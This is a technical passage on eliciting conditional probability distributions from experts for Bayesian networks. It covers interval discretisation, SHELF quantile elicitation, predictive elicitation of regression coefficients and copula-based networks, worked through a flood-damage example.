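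Tails matter most in risk analysis. Langseth and colleagues warn that reliability analysts who do not check how their intervals affect the results may considerably underestimate the probability of unwanted events. They estimate that even refined methods need about 30 intervals per variable. For a system that works until the last of its three components fails, the calculation must handle 30⁴, or 810,000, numbers at once. Ten components would require 30¹¹, or about 2 × 10¹⁶, numbers, which is too many for any computer in practice.

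### Where to put the cuts

Equal intervals are simple but wasteful. In *Nonuniform dynamic discretization in hybrid networks*, first presented in 1997, Kozlov and Koller (2013) needed about five times as many intervals to approximate a narrow bell curve when the intervals were equal as when they were narrow where the curve was high or steep and wide elsewhere. However, Kozlov and Koller already knew the curve, while an analyst who is about to question an expert does not.

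In *Uncertainties in conditional probability tables of discrete Bayesian Belief Networks*, Rohmer (2020) summarises two comparisons of rules for choosing cuts from data. Nojavan's team tried three automatic rules on a small model of chlorophyll in Finnish lakes: intervals of equal width, intervals with equal numbers of observations, and intervals that preserve summary statistics such as the mean and variance. No rule was best on every measure. Beuzen's team used a four-variable model of coastal erosion and found that an algorithm that chose the cuts to predict the outcome gave the best predictions, followed by cuts chosen by hand.

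That algorithm needs records of the outcome, which analysts usually lack when they turn to experts. It is therefore encouraging that hand-made cuts came second, though this result comes from a single small network. Rohmer notes that choosing cuts by hand also helps keep the intervals physically meaningful.

### Ranked nodes on a continuous scale

Cut points need particular care in the ranked nodes method, which fills a probability table from a weight for each parent and a spread. The method requires the child's middle state to be the most likely when the parents are in their middle states. If an expert disagrees and the quantity is continuous, the analyst can move the cut points until the expert agrees.

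*Portraying probabilistic relationships of continuous nodes in Bayesian networks with ranked nodes method* (Laitila and Virtanen, 2022) illustrates this with a machine whose price and weekly use determine how many months it runs before it needs thorough maintenance. More expensive machines run longer, and heavier use shortens that time. The cut points correspond as follows.

| Position on the 0–1 scale | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
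|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price (euros) | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,700 | 2,100 |
| Weekly use (hours) | 80 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Time to maintenance (months) | 1 | 25 | 73 | 121 |

The expert checks each column and adjusts the cuts if it looks wrong. For example, the expert checks whether 73 months is the most likely time for a machine that costs 1,700 euros and runs 30 hours a week. The expert then gives the most likely time for two unbalanced cases, an expensive machine in heavy use (49 months) and a cheap one in light use (97 months). These answers determine both the rule for combining the parents and the parents' weights. The expert chooses the spread by trial and error.

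Under the older practice, all variables had to have the same number of intervals, and the weights were valid only for the original cuts. If the analyst recut the price into four intervals, the range from 1,200 to 1,400 euros would move from the bottom third of the 0–1 scale to the bottom quarter. The same weights could then give a completely different distribution for the same machine.

Laitila and Virtanen solve this by treating the original cuts as a permanent conversion between real units and the 0–1 scale, interpolating linearly between the columns. A price of 1,300 euros always converts to 1/6. In what they call static discretisation, the analyst can recut each variable as finely as the analysis requires, and the software calculates a new table from the old weights. The new cuts stay fixed while the network is in use.

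In the paper's example, narrowing the intervals greatly lowered the probability that a machine needs maintenance within 25 months. For a machine that costs 1,350 euros and runs 42 hours a week, the probability was about 30% with intervals of 1,200 to 1,400 euros and 40 to 50 hours, and under 2% with intervals half as wide. The underlying formula gives about 0.1% for exactly 1,350 euros and 42 hours. The wider intervals gave such a high probability because they also covered cheaper machines in heavier use.

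### Letting software refine the intervals

Analysts rarely know in advance where fine intervals will be needed, because that depends on what users later enter. Neil, Tailor and colleagues point out in *Modelling Dependable Systems using Hybrid Bayesian Networks* that the Hugin and Netica programs of 2005 made users fix the intervals beforehand, so results for quantities with a wide range were crude. Their alternative, dynamic discretisation, is part of the commercial program AgenaRisk.

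The software starts with a few rough intervals, builds the tables and calculates each variable's distribution, given any evidence the user has entered. It then estimates the error from treating the density as flat within each interval. It splits the intervals with the largest errors, rebuilds the tables and repeats until the results are accurate enough. When the user enters new evidence, the process starts again.

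Kozlov and Koller had earlier refined the intervals for several variables jointly, which required a special data structure. Neil and colleagues' version cuts each variable separately, so it works with ordinary algorithms for discrete networks. In one test, they estimated a system's failure rate after five failures in 2,000 hours. The software calculated a mean of 0.00249 failures per hour, and the exact answer was 0.0025.

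Laitila and Virtanen combined this algorithm with ranked nodes. They compared it with fixed intervals for a machine that costs 1,350 euros and runs 70 hours a week. The formula in this example is simple enough to work out exactly, and the last column shows the exact results.

| Time to maintenance (months) | 10 equal intervals | 50 equal intervals | 13 dynamic intervals | Exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
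| Mean | 12.6 | 14.3 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Variance | 35.8 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| 5% quantile | 2.1 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| 1% quantile | 1.2 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 8.7 |

Ten fixed intervals gave a reasonable mean but nearly seven times the correct variance. The 13 dynamic intervals did about as well as 50 fixed ones, but both overstated the variance somewhat, partly because spreading probability evenly across an interval widens the distribution.

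Dynamic discretisation does not reduce what the expert has to provide, though. Each time the software splits an interval, it calculates new rows for the table from a continuous formula. In the failure-rate example, the formulas were standard gamma and Poisson distributions. If an expert has given only one row for depths of 1 to 2 metres, the software can split the interval at 1.5 metres but has no basis for giving the two halves different rows.

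Ranked nodes can supply such a formula because the expert in the machine example has in effect described a continuous conditional distribution. The cuts and weights give a most likely time for any price and weekly use, and the spread puts a bell curve around it on the 0–1 scale. The fine tables add no knowledge to this description. They are accurate only in the sense that they match the formula, so if the formula is wrong between the cases the expert checked, smaller intervals will reproduce the error in more detail.

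### Why software favoured intervals

Langseth and colleagues give a "purely technical reason" why most Bayesian networks have only discrete variables. To answer a question, the software fixes the variables whose values the user knows, multiplies distributions together, and sums over the variables the question isn't about. Each of these operations, when applied to tables, produces another table, so a program needs only one kind of data structure.

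Continuous variables do not always have this convenient property. *A Review of Inference Algorithms for Hybrid Bayesian Networks* (Salmerón, Rumí and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a parent that follows a bell curve and a child whose density is a polynomial. Their product mixes exponentials and polynomials, and further variables can bring in other kinds of function. The software has to integrate these products, but the integrals often have no exact formula.

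Normal distributions are the main exception, because they stay normal when combined through linear relationships. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter published an efficient exact algorithm for discrete networks in 1988. In 1992, Lauritzen extended the approach to conditional linear Gaussian networks, which mix discrete and continuous variables but don't allow a discrete variable to have a continuous parent.

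Normal networks also required awkward questions. Hanea and colleagues describe asking an expert how many "normal units" a child variable would move if one parent variable moved up by one unit. The expert would have to answer again if the analyst added or removed a parent. Anyone who wanted a skewed distribution, a threshold or an easier question had good reason to use intervals. Hanea and colleagues proposed copulas as another way to avoid these problems, but they still cut the finished continuous network into intervals so that discrete software could update it quickly.

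From 2001, one group of researchers approximated distributions with pieces of exponential curves instead of flat steps, and others later used polynomials. Sampling methods draw thousands of random cases from the network and count the results, so they can handle almost any distribution. However, they are slow, and they are poor at rare events because an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 turns up on average only once in 10,000 samples. In Langseth and colleagues' experience, discretisation with a moderate number of intervals was about twice as fast as the exponential pieces, which were about a thousand times faster than sampling of similar quality.

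Several popular tools still reflect this history. The R package bnlearn accepts discrete networks, normal networks and the restricted mixture of the two, according to Sahlin's 2017 Lund University lecture, *Bayesian Networks*. The *Detail* page of the manual for Tetrad, a causal-modelling program, lists the same three types among the program's main model families. In a 2018 survey by Salmerón and colleagues, Hugin and Bayes Server used conditional Gaussian models, while AgenaRisk and BayesiaLab divided continuous variables into intervals.

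Modellers who want other continuous distributions can choose from several tools. AgenaRisk accepts formulas for distributions such as the gamma and cuts them into intervals automatically. Salmerón and colleagues list Analytica, JAGS and Stan as tools that handle many kinds of distribution, mainly by sampling. The open-source Python library pgmpy now lets users define each variable's distribution as a function of its parents, in networks that mix discrete and continuous variables. Software limits alone therefore no longer justify asking an expert about intervals, although the expert and the analyst may have other reasons to use them.

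### What intervals do well

Experts and decision makers often think in thresholds. A fire service may evacuate a street when the water reaches a certain depth, and a loss adjuster may remember whether the water reached the electrical sockets but not its exact height. Laitila and Virtanen suggest that an expert might naturally picture one quantity in three ranges and another in seven, and their method allows this. They do not test whether experts give better answers that way.

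A table can also represent any shape of dependence that its intervals are fine enough to capture. Damage may barely rise with depth until the water reaches the sockets and then jump. Houses of a certain type may either dry out cheaply or be total losses, with little in between. A linear formula with a normal spread can represent neither pattern, but an expert can write both into a table. Because a table accepts any shape, it also accepts mistakes, such as a tired expert giving less damage at 3 metres than at 2.

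Thresholds are also where good cuts matter most. Suppose the sockets are 0.3 metres above the floor, and damage is about 5,000 euros in shallower floods and 40,000 euros in floods between 0.3 and 1 metre deep. Two intervals with a cut at 0.3 metres lose almost no information. If the first interval runs from 0 to 1 metre, it contains the jump in damage, so the expert can only give a mixture of the two outcomes.

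## Asking for quantiles at chosen parent values and fitting a curve

An analyst can ask the loss adjuster about damage at exact values of depth and warning time, such as 1 metre of water with no warning, instead of dividing each variable into intervals. The loss adjuster describes the full distribution of damage for one case and answers shorter questions about a few others. The analyst then uses a formula to calculate the distribution for all other combinations of depth and warning time.

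### Three ways to ask about one flood

Once the analyst has fixed the parents' values, damage is a single uncertain quantity. Many analysts elicit its distribution with the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a free package of advice, record sheets and software for sessions with experts. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017) describes three kinds of question that SHELF offers.

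Holzhauer, Hampson and colleagues (2021), in *Eliciting judgements about dependent quantities of interest*, describe the usual order for asking an expert for quantiles. The expert first gives the lowest and highest plausible values, then the median, and finally either the quartiles, which cut the distribution into four equally likely parts, or the tertiles, which cut it into three. People's ranges tend to be too narrow, and starting with the extremes encourages experts to think of everything that could happen before they settle on a central value. The team prefers tertiles because three equal parts seem easier to think about than four.

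The analyst can also name a value and ask for a probability, for example the chance that damage stays under 50,000 euros. Three such questions are enough to fit a simple curve.

The expert can instead build a histogram out of chips. Suppose the adjuster has 20 chips, each representing a 5% probability, and bins 20,000 euros wide. The adjuster puts two chips on damage up to 20,000 euros, eight on 20,000 to 40,000, five on the next bin, three on the next, and one on each of the last two, which end at 120,000. Half the chips lie below 40,000 euros, so that is the median. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of elicitation for clinical trials, reports that researchers value this method because experts find it intuitive. But it is crude in the tails, because with 20 chips the adjuster cannot give any bin a probability between zero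 and 5%. The analyst's choice of bins may also influence how high the adjuster thinks the damage could go.

The same review considers questionnaires less reliable than structured interviews, because experts who fill them in without a statistician's help quite often answer on the wrong scale. SHELF sessions have a facilitator partly for this reason. When there are several experts, they first answer separately, then discuss their differences, and finally agree on what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the whole discussion. They can usually accept one distribution on those terms even if their own opinions still differ.

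### Fitting a curve to three answers

Suppose the adjuster considers 1 metre of water with no warning and gives 15, 40 and 90 thousand euros as the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The analyst tries a lognormal distribution, with σ as the standard deviation of the logarithm of damage. If the median is 40, the outer quantiles are

40 × e^(−1.645σ) and 40 × e^(1.645σ)

Matching the lower answer takes a σ of 0.60, and matching the upper one takes 0.49. The average is about 0.54, which misses both.

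| | Adjuster's answer | Fitted lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 5% quantile | 15 | 16 |
| Median | 40 | 40 |
| 95% quantile | 90 | 98 |
| Probability of more than 90 | 5% | 6.8% |
| 99% quantile | not asked | 142 |

The small difference between 90 and 98 grows further into the upper tail. The fitted curve gives damage above 150,000 euros a probability of 0.8%, about twice what a lognormal matched to the upper answer alone would give. That difference would matter to an insurer concerned with very large claims. The analyst could lower the fitted median to 38, which brings the outer quantiles to 15 and 93, but then the curve would no longer match the adjuster's median, which is probably the answer the adjuster knows best.

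The analyst should show the adjuster the chosen compromise and give them a chance to object. *Tools to Support the Sheffield Elicitation Framework* (2025), the manual for SHELF's software, describes programs that fit several families of curve and display the probabilities and percentiles each one implies. The most useful ones to show are those the expert has not given. In *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes*, for example, the code fits a normal curve to a 5% quantile of 30 and a 95% quantile of 40, then displays the 1% and 99% quantiles, which are about 28 and 42. In the damage example, the analyst would ask the adjuster whether one house in a hundred would really suffer more than 142,000 euros of damage. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes an online version that offers the curve with the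 best least-squares fit. The expert can accept that curve, choose another or change their answers.

An expert's quantiles don't determine the tails, even if the fitted curve passes through all of them exactly. Gosling (2018), in *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions*, shows this with a normal curve, a t distribution and a Cauchy distribution that share the same median and quartiles. If the median is 100 and the quartiles are 90 and 110, the 99% quantile is 134 for the normal curve, 146 for the t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom and 418 for the Cauchy. Asking for the 10% and 90% quantiles as well would distinguish these curves if experts answered precisely. But Gosling supposes that each answer may be off by 2.5 percentage points and by a small amount in value, and finds that practically any symmetric curve with one peak still fits. The analyst should therefore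 try several tail shapes and check whether the decision changes.

### Why experts predict outcomes instead of coefficients

The simplest way to extend one distribution to all parent values is the linear-normal model, with mean a + bW + cT and standard deviation σ. The adjuster does not know a, b, c or σ exactly, so a full description also needs a distribution for these four numbers.

The analyst could ask for the coefficients directly, which *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022) calls structural elicitation. But a is hard to estimate because it is the damage from a flood with no water and no warning, which no adjuster has ever assessed. The meaning of b is clearer, though few adjusters think in euros per metre with the warning time held constant. In predictive elicitation, the expert predicts observable outcomes, and the analyst works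 back to the coefficients. *Adaptive Forecasting Models Based on Predictive Distributions* (Winkler, Smiths and Kulkarni, 1978) took this approach to forecasting because models and their parameters are hard to think about intuitively.

Joseph Kadane and four colleagues published an influential predictive method for linear models in 1980. *An Elicitation Method for Multiple Linear Regression Models* (Garthwaite and Dickey, 1990) describes how it works. The expert considers several settings of the parents. At each one, the expert gives the median outcome and then repeatedly halves the upper part of the distribution, which produces the 75%, 87.5% and 93.75% quantiles. The analyst then presents imaginary results and asks for new medians and upper quartiles at various settings. For example, the analyst might say, "Suppose a house in 1 metre of water turned out to have 55,000 euros of damage."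 If one surprising house changes the adjuster's predictions a lot, the adjuster was unsure of the coefficients. The changes at other depths show which errors would occur together. A computer turns the answers into a joint distribution for the coefficients and the spread.

Garthwaite and Dickey criticise two parts of the 1980 method, which Dickey had worked on. It asks for quantiles in the tails, which people judge poorly, and it asks experts to revise their opinions after hearing imaginary results, which people do too little. When the 1980 team used the tail questions to estimate how much an expert knew about the spread, they often got extreme values. Garthwaite and Dickey avoid the tail questions and use far fewer imaginary results, though they found no way to eliminate the imaginary results entirely.

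They measure the spread with a question that adapts well to floods: if two similar houses have the same water and the same warning, how far apart will their repair bills be? For a bell curve, the median gap between two houses is about 0.95σ, so if an adjuster thinks the gap is equally likely to be above or below 25,000 euros, the implied σ is about 26,000 euros. The expert then gives quartiles for the average outcome over a very large number of cases, so that differences between individual cases average out. These two questions separate the variability between houses from the adjuster's uncertainty about the average.

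Falconer and colleagues consider predictive elicitation more complex and time-consuming than asking about parameters, and the analyst has to design it afresh for each task. The analyst also has to infer which coefficients fit the predictions, so the result depends on the formula. Garthwaite and Dickey cite earlier research in which linear formulas reproduced people's predictions well in a wide variety of situations. This is some evidence that a linear model describes what experts believe, though their beliefs may differ from how floods behave.

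### Checking whether effects add up

To find the three coefficients for the median, the analyst needs at least three answers. Suppose the adjuster gives these medians, in thousands of euros:

- 1 metre of water, no warning: 40
- 2 metres, no warning: 70
- 1 metre, ten hours' warning: 30

The second metre adds 30, and ten hours' warning saves 10, or 1 per hour. The formula is

median = 10 + 30W − T

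and it predicts 60 for 2 metres with ten hours' warning. If the analyst stops here, nothing can go wrong visibly, because three coefficients always fit three answers exactly.

So the analyst asks about this fourth case, and the adjuster says 50. Ten hours' warning saves 20 in deep water but only 10 in shallow water, perhaps because deeper water would have ruined more of the things that people carry upstairs. Depth and warning interact. A formula with an extra term for their product fits all four answers:

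median = 10 + 30W − WT

In the new formula, each hour of warning saves 1,000 euros per metre of water. The adjuster earlier gave a median of 60 for 2 metres and three hours' warning. The new formula gives 64, which is closer than the old formula's 67.

Software could easily hide this interaction. An additive formula fitted to all four answers by least squares is off by only 2.5 on each, which looks like ordinary imprecision. It may be just that, since an adjuster who rounds to the nearest 10,000 might say 50 when 55 would be closer to the truth. The analyst should describe the pattern to the adjuster in words and ask whether a warning really saves twice as much in 2 metres of water as in 1.

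Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale. If effects multiply instead of adding, the second metre multiplies the median by 70/40 = 1.75, and ten hours' warning multiplies it by 30/40 = 0.75. Without an interaction term, the prediction for the fourth case is then 40 × 1.75 × 0.75 = 52.5, which is close to the adjuster's 50.

The choice of cases affects how precisely the answers determine the coefficients. If the adjuster's errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 10, the slope has a standard deviation of 14 per metre when two cases are 1 metre apart and 71 per metre when they are 0.2 metres apart. But widely spaced cases can include unusual floods, which experts know less about. Garthwaite and Dickey let the expert choose the case they could predict most accurately, as if for a reward, and their program then usually changes one variable by a quarter to a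 half of its practical range. Their procedure cannot handle interactions or discrete parents, so it would not suit this example.

The cases also need to vary the parents separately. Hosack's *Indirect prior elicitation for generalised linear models with R package indirect* uses the condition number, which indicates how much small errors in the answers can be magnified in the coefficients. In one example, it is 4.3 for a design equivalent to the adjuster's first three cases. It rises to 34 when the two parents increase almost together, as they would if the analyst asked about 1 metre with no warning, 1.1 metres with no warning and 1.9 metres with ten hours of warning.

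### SHELF's extension method

A conditional distribution needs more than a formula for its median. SHELF's extension method gets the rest from one full distribution, which the analyst moves along a curve of medians. The parent variable could be water depth, a drug's effect in an earlier trial or a score on an AI benchmark.

Holzhauer and colleagues used this method for fevipiprant, an asthma drug. Earlier trials had measured how much the drug lowered eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, in patients' sputum. The company developing the drug wanted to know how much it would reduce asthma attacks, but those trials had no data on attacks. Five company experts, two of them from the drug's team, met for four hours.

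1. The analysts took the distribution of the parent, the reduction in eosinophils, from trial data. Its median was 66%.
2. They asked for a full distribution of the reduction in attacks if eosinophils fell by 65%, a rounder number. The group agreed on a 30% chance that attacks would fall by less than 25%, a 50% chance of less than 35%, and a 30% chance of more than 40%.
3. They asked only for the median reduction in attacks if eosinophils fell by 50%, then 75%, 60% and 70%. This order, with the outer values first, was meant to make the experts think carefully about each answer.
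4. They joined the medians with straight lines on a logarithmic scale and moved the full distribution along them.

In the second step, the software fitted a beta distribution with limits of 0 and 70%. Its median was 33.4%, although the group had said 35%. The experts saw the curve and accepted it.

In the fourth step, the analysts chose to keep the spread constant on the logarithmic scale, which made it narrower on the original scale at a 50% fall in eosinophils and wider at 75%. The facilitator pointed this out, and the experts agreed that it matched their beliefs. To get the overall distribution for attacks, the software repeatedly drew a reduction in eosinophils and then a reduction in attacks given that value. An app described in R Documentation's *Elicitation with the extension method* can show the conditional distribution at any value of the parent, so experts can check it at values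 they weren't asked about.

The later trials of fevipiprant essentially ruled out the company's target of 40% fewer attacks. Holzhauer and colleagues consider the experts' judgements consistent with this result but are cautious about drawing conclusions from one example. The result is weak evidence for the conditional distributions, because the experts thought only that the target would probably be missed, and one trial outcome cannot show whether their medians at 50%, 60%, 70% and 75% were right.

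For the flooded house, the choice of spread makes a large difference. With 1 metre of water and no warning, the lognormal curve has a median of 40 and 5% and 95% quantiles of 16 and 98. At 2 metres, still with no warning, the median is 70. Shifting the whole curve up by 30 gives a 5% to 95% range of 46 to 128, while multiplying it by 70/40 gives 29 to 171. Shifting the curve down to a median of 19 for very shallow water makes the 5% quantile negative.

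A full distribution at a second point helps to choose between shifting and multiplying. The adjuster gave quantiles of 20, 60 and 150 earlier for a depth of 2 metres and three hours' warning. Shifting the first curve to a median of 60 gives outer quantiles of 36 and 118. Multiplying it to reach the same median gives 24 and 147, which fits this adjuster much better. The spread could still follow another pattern at other depths, for instance by narrowing in very deep water, where nearly everything is ruined.

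With one parent, the extension method needs only one full distribution and about four medians. SHELF's instructions describe it for a single parent. If the analyst used five values each for depth and warning time and asked about every pair, the adjuster would have to give 25 medians. Fitting a formula such as 10 + 30W − WT takes only four, but the medians between them must then follow the formula's shape.

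### Variables with natural limits

Linear models work poorly for variables with limits, such as a living patient's breathing rate, which stays between 0 and about 40 breaths a minute. Magrini, Luciani and Stefanini (2018), in *Generalized Beta Regression to Elicit Conditional Distributions of Medical Variables*, point out that a linear model can predict impossible values and doesn't account for how the spread narrows near the limits. There are mathematical fixes, but their coefficients mean little to a physician.

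Their method divides values into three ranges that physicians already know: abnormally low, normal and abnormally high. For breathing, the normal range is 15 to 25 breaths. The ranges have equal widths on a new scale from −1.5 to 1.5, with the middle of the normal range at 0. The physician then considers one cause at a time, with all others normal, and says where in these ranges the average breathing rate would be. For panic disorder, a published study of 25 patients reported a mean of 28.8, which is a quarter of the way into the high range, or 0.75 on the new scale.

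The method combines the causes with an S-shaped curve:

average on the new scale = −1.5 + 3 / (1 + 5^(−S))

S is the sum of the causes' effects. A cause has an effect of 1 if, when it is in the middle of its high range, it raises the breathing rate to 32.5 breaths a minute, the middle of the high range for breathing. Panic disorder has an effect of 0.68.

Two of the causes in the example are shunt (blood that bypasses the lungs' air sacs) and dead space (inhaled air that never reaches them). Each has an effect of 1, which adds 12.5 breaths a minute to the normal rate of 20. Adding the two effects linearly would give 45, which is above the limit. With S = 2, the curve gives 38.3. The software reported this figure to the physician as a position within the high range, and the physician raised it to the equivalent of 38.5 to allow for an interaction.

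The physician answered one more question to set the spread for the whole model, giving a lower quartile of 18 breaths for an average patient in the middle of the normal range. A beta distribution makes the spread narrower towards 0 and 40. Finally, the physician says how many patients each judgement is based on, and the software treats these as a small imaginary study to work out how uncertain each coefficient is. The effect of shunt, based on five patients, has a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.05 for panic disorder. The interaction, which represents the physician's small correction, has a coefficient of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so it is hardly distinguishable from zero.

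Counting patients is easier than giving quantiles for coefficients, but it assumes that the patients a physician remembers are like a random sample, and striking cases are probably easier to remember. The method also assumes that each cause's effect has the same direction throughout. It has had little testing. Luciani, one of its three designers, acted as the expert in the worked example, and Magrini and colleagues leave a comparison with real patient data to future work.

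### When the analyst adds a parent

Suppose someone points out that damage also depends on how fast the water flows, and the analyst adds flow speed to the graph. The old coefficient for depth is then wrong, even if the adjuster's answers were perfect.

Suppose that, ignoring warning time, each extra metre of depth adds 20,000 euros of damage at a given speed, and each extra metre per second adds 20,000 euros at a given depth. If floods that are 1 metre deeper are also 0.5 metres per second faster on average, then average damage rises by 20,000 + 0.5 × 20,000 = 30,000 euros per metre of depth. An adjuster who is asked only about depth will say 30,000, which is right for a model without speed. In a model that includes speed, the coefficient for depth should be 20,000, because 30,000 would count part of the current's damage twice.

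Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Prior knowledge elicitation* that, outside physics-like models, parameters often have meaning only within their own model. The effect of depth, for example, depends on which other variables are in the formula, whereas a star's weight is the same in any model.

Predictions hold up better when the graph changes. "Average damage in 1 metre of water, at whatever speeds such floods have" is still a meaningful answer afterwards. *Prior Elicitation for Generalised Linear Models and Extensions* (Hosack, 2023) uses this to let the analyst try different formulas on the same answers after the session, for example with and without an interaction, as long as the scenarios included the variables. If a new parent such as speed is added, the old answers are averages over fast and slow floods, so the adjuster has to answer new questions that specify the speed.

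### One mistake can affect every depth

As with the 1,000 insured houses earlier, an error in the adjuster's estimate of an average applies to every similar house. Fitting a formula also spreads the error to other depths, because all the answers are used to estimate the same coefficients. An analyst who samples the damage for each house separately misses the correlation between houses that this shared error creates.

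For example, using depth alone, suppose the adjuster estimates an average of 40 at 1 metre and 70 at 2 metres, each with a standard deviation of 10 and independent errors. If the relationship is a straight line, the average at 1.4 metres is 0.6 times the first average plus 0.4 times the second, and at 1.6 metres the weights are swapped. Both predictions have a standard deviation of 7.2, and their errors have a correlation of 0.92.

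The table is for a hypothetical town with 50 houses at each of these two depths. It compares drawing the two averages once for the whole town with drawing them again for each house. It leaves out the variability between houses, and all figures are in thousands of euros.

| | Best estimate | Standard deviation, drawn once | Standard deviation, drawn afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total damage to 100 houses | 5,500 | 707 | 72 |
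| Saving for one house if a wall lowers the water from 1.6 to 1.4 metres | 6 | 2.8 | 10.2 |

Independent draws make the total look almost ten times more certain than it is. For the wall, they overstate the uncertainty instead, giving a 28% chance that lowering the water increases average damage when the adjuster's beliefs imply only 2%. Both procedures give the same distribution for a single house at one depth, so checking the model one case at a time would never reveal the problem.

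The remedy is to draw one set of coefficients, use it to calculate the damage to every house, and then repeat with a new set. This is equivalent to making the coefficients parents of each house's damage in the graph.

Hosack's package calculates the joint distribution of the coefficients that this requires. If m lists the expert's central answers, V holds their variances and each row of the matrix X describes one case, the coefficients follow a multivariate normal distribution with

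mean = (XᵀV⁻¹X)⁻¹XᵀV⁻¹m and covariance = (XᵀV⁻¹X)⁻¹

For the two depths above, this gives an intercept of 10 with a standard deviation of 22, a slope of 30 with a standard deviation of 14, and a correlation of −0.95 between them. If the analyst kept only the two standard deviations and dropped the correlation, the average at 1.5 metres would appear to have a standard deviation of 31 instead of the correct 7.

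This formula assumes that the adjuster's errors at 1 and 2 metres are independent. Hosack considers this often reasonable if the cases are well spread out, but it would be wrong if the adjuster were mainly unsure about builders' prices, which affect all depths alike. In the later paper, Hosack therefore adds a question about an imaginary result, as Kadane's team did: if average damage at 1 metre turned out to be 50 instead of 40, what would the adjuster now expect at 2 metres? An answer of 70 means that the two errors are independent. An answer of 76 implies a correlation of 0.6, which raises the standard deviation of the town's total from 707 to 894. The expert gives only a new median, because revising a whole range is harder. People tend to revise too little, which would make the estimated correlation too low.

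### Depths nobody asked about

Both formulas for median damage fit the adjuster's four answers well, and they give nearly the same values for floods between those the adjuster was asked about. Outside that range, their values soon diverge.

| Depth and warning | 10 + 30W − WT | Effects multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 metres, 5 hours | 47.5 | 45.8 |
| 2 metres, 10 hours | 50.0 | 52.5 |
| 4 metres, no warning | 130.0 | 214.4 |
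| 2 metres, 40 hours | −10.0 | 22.1 |

The first formula also implies that deeper water does less damage when there is more than 30 hours' warning. In the second, damage grows by 75% with every metre of depth, so it eventually exceeds the value of the house.

The calculated uncertainty does little to protect against choosing the wrong formula. In the example with two depths, the standard deviation of the average grows from 7 at 1.5 metres to 22 at 3 metres and 36 at 4 metres, but these figures assume that the relationship is a straight line. At 4 metres, the multiplying formula gives a result more than two of these standard deviations above the line, although the adjuster's answers hardly favour one formula over the other.

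Asking about extreme parent values reduces the danger. SHELF's extension method normally includes the parent's 5% and 95% quantiles, but a tenth of cases still fall outside that range. In the asthma study, the outer points were close to the 10% and 90% quantiles, so about a fifth of the distribution lay outside the range where the experts gave medians. The deepest few per cent of floods may account for much of the loss. Asking about a depth of 4 metres would show which formula is closer to the adjuster's beliefs, but the answer is less useful if the adjuster has never seen a house in 4 metres of water.

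## Building the model from separate distributions and rank correlations

An analyst can also build the network by asking the loss adjuster to describe depth, warning time and damage separately, each across all the floods in the area. The adjuster then judges how strongly damage correlates with depth and with warning time. A formula converts these answers into a distribution of damage for every combination of depth and warning time, so the analyst doesn't have to ask about damage at any particular depth.

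Dorota Kurowicka and Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology introduced such networks in 2004 and developed them further with Anca Hanea. They called them non-parametric because each variable can have a distribution of any shape. Ramousse, Mendoza-Lugo and colleagues (2024), in *Elicitation of Rank Correlations with Probabilities of Concordance*, prefer the name "Gaussian copula-based Bayesian networks", which names the main assumption. Paprotny and colleagues' flood-loss network is of this type, with correlations calculated from records. Without such records, experts have to supply the correlations.

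### Joining two distributions

Rank correlation measures how closely high values of one variable go with high values of another. The analyst calculates it by replacing each flood's depth and damage with their positions in their own distributions, so that a depth at its 90% quantile becomes 0.9, and then taking the ordinary correlation between these positions. The result, r, is 1 if deeper water always does more damage and −1 if it always does less. Only the order of the values matters, so if building prices double, the analyst can update the damage distribution and keep the correlation.

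Two marginal distributions and a rank correlation still don't determine how often 2 metres of water comes with damage of over 100,000 euros. For that, the analyst needs a copula, a function that joins separate marginal distributions into one joint distribution:

P(W ≤ w and D ≤ d) = C(F(w), G(d))

F(w) and G(d) are the positions of w and d in the marginal distributions of depth and damage, and C is the copula. Abe Sklar showed in 1959 that every joint distribution has this form.

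Analysts usually choose the normal copula, which works like this:

1. Convert the depth to its position in its own distribution, and then to the value with the same position on a standard bell curve. This value is the depth's score, z. For the 90% quantile, z is 1.28.
2. Give the score for damage a normal distribution with mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two scores. It is always close to r.
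3. Convert the damage scores back to euros through the damage distribution.

Suppose the adjuster gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of 0.3, 0.9 and 2.7 metres for depth, and 7,500, 30,000 and 120,000 euros for damage. Lognormal curves match both sets exactly. The 90% quantile of depth is about 2.1 metres. At that depth, with ρ = 0.71, the mean score for damage is 0.71 × 1.28 = 0.91, so the median damage is at the 82% quantile of the overall damage distribution, or 64,000 euros. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.71, so the 90% range runs from about the 40% to the 98% quantile, or from 24,000 to 172,000 euros.

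For exactly 2 metres, the same calculation gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of 23, 61 and 163 thousand euros. The adjuster earlier gave 20, 60 and 150 when asked directly about 2 metres with three hours' warning. A large gap in a comparison like this would be a reason to go back to the adjuster.

The normal copula is popular mainly because it is fast. Hanea and colleagues (2006) explain that, with other copulas, the software may have to solve several nested integrals for every random sample and redraw all the samples whenever a user enters new evidence. A large model could run for days. With the normal copula, a short formula gives the conditional distribution.

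They had also tried drawing the samples once, with a different copula, and using them to fill the tables of a discrete network. In a model of flight crew alertness, 10,000 samples were far too few. For a crew with little sleep and a long flight, the network put median alertness at the 35% quantile of the overall distribution, while direct sampling put it at the 15% quantile. The table for alertness had 1,000 rows, so each row was filled from only about ten samples. With 800,000 samples, the two methods agreed.

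### How many answers the expert gives

Every arrow in the graph needs one correlation. For the house, the arrow from depth to damage has an ordinary rank correlation. The arrow from warning time has a conditional rank correlation, which measures how closely damage is related to warning time among floods of the same depth. A third parent's correlation would apply among floods with the same depth and warning time, and so on. The analyst or the expert chooses the order of the parents.

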